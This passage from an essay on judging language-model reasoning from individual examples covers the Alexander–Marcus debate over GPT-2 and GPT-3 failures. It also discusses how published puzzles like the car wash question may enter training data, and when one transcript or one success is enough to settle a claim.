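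Alexander also disputed some of the grading. Marcus had counted it as a failure when GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". The newer model gave the same answer, and Alexander thought the answer was right, because Americans don't tell one another that they are fluent in English. When he wrote instead that someone had grown up in Trenton and asked for their most likely first language, the model continued with "English". The original prompt could be read as a logic exercise, which is how Marcus graded it, or as a person talking about themselves, which fits the model's answer.

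Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. The objection is sound. If a model passes each of these prompts half the time and never changes, anyone who retests six of its failures will see three passes on average, and four or more about 34% of the time.

Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, which had 80 prompts after they removed duplicates. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. One prompt described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five. Davis and Marcus found the replies much less bizarre than before, an improvement that strict grading only partly captures. Because the original prompts were ones that AI Dungeon had failed, neither percentage measures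 GPT-3's common sense in general.

Alexander's best argument is that if people have some kind of intelligence these models will always lack, then a failure the next model corrects can't have been a sign of that lack. He conceded that this doesn't make Marcus wrong, since someone could repair every listed fault in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and it would still not be intelligent.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, called the argument true as far as it went. In a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Later results partly support both of them. Models stopped failing on most of the listed examples within about two years, so those examples were bad evidence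 of a permanent limit. But people kept finding new failures just as simple, and the car wash question stumped most models almost four years after this exchange.

### When the example becomes training data

A published example is a worse test of later models, because the text they train on may include it. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means*, Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, says the car wash question no longer works: "Because it's on Reddit, you can't use those examples anymore." She may be right about some models, but the article reports no test of this. She also explains that a model learns nothing from a correction until its developer trains it again, so a post can't change a model overnight. In Horrocks's runs about three months after the original post, many replies were still wrong.

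Similar suspicions arose before the car wash prompt. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about stray correlations with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had previously answered it with nonsense, but now gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The repetition could mean that OpenAI had trained the model on that question, or it could come from post-training in general, which makes replies more alike. That June, Davis and Marcus also noticed that their result for the bathing-suit prompt and Alexander's began with almost the same 15 words.

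The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a newer case in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, a January 2026 blog post. A user had described to OpenAI's o1 a form of chess in which knights and bishops swap both places and moves. This is ordinary chess except for how the pieces look, but o1 praised its "fresh layer of complexity". The user then added that each piece would be carved to look like the other, which makes the game identical to ordinary chess. After 28 seconds of reasoning, o1 wrote a 1,406-word reply that missed this.

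Readers of the post tried the puzzle on newer models. One reported that GPT-5.2 with thinking on got it right immediately. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode and identified the mistake in its thinking mode, but noted that the puzzle was by then on the internet, so it could have been in the model's training data or turned up in a search. Gelman thinks developers respond to such examples with general improvements as well as patches.

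A pass on a published example can therefore mean that the model has improved, trained on the answer, or looked it up. A failure is easier to interpret, because the model failed even though it may have had help. To find out why a model passed, a tester needs new questions of the same kind. Alexander did this by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's, and reports no sign of special treatment, though he doesn't print the extra prompts. Knowing when a model's training data ends also helps, since the model can't have learned a puzzle from text written after that date.

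### When one example is enough

A single failure disproves a claim that something never happens. If a company claims that its assistant never recommends walking to a car wash, one genuine transcript of it doing so refutes the claim, no matter how many attempts it took. The transcript has to be complete, though, because a cropped screenshot may leave out a system prompt or an earlier message that told the model to answer that way. Rerunning the prompt is a useful but inconclusive check, because a rare reply may not come up again.

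A single success can refute a claim that a model can't do something, as long as the success is unlikely to be luck. A model that chooses "drive" from two options might have done so for no good reason, but one that writes that 30031 is 59 × 509, without a calculator or a search, almost certainly didn't guess.

A single example can also show how often a model would give an answer if it includes the model's probabilities, as with GPT-4.1's near-certain "Yes" to the Obama question. Those probabilities apply only to one wording and format, however. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash when Li and colleagues read its probabilities, but it chose driving in only one of ten runs when Opper asked for a reason as well as a choice.
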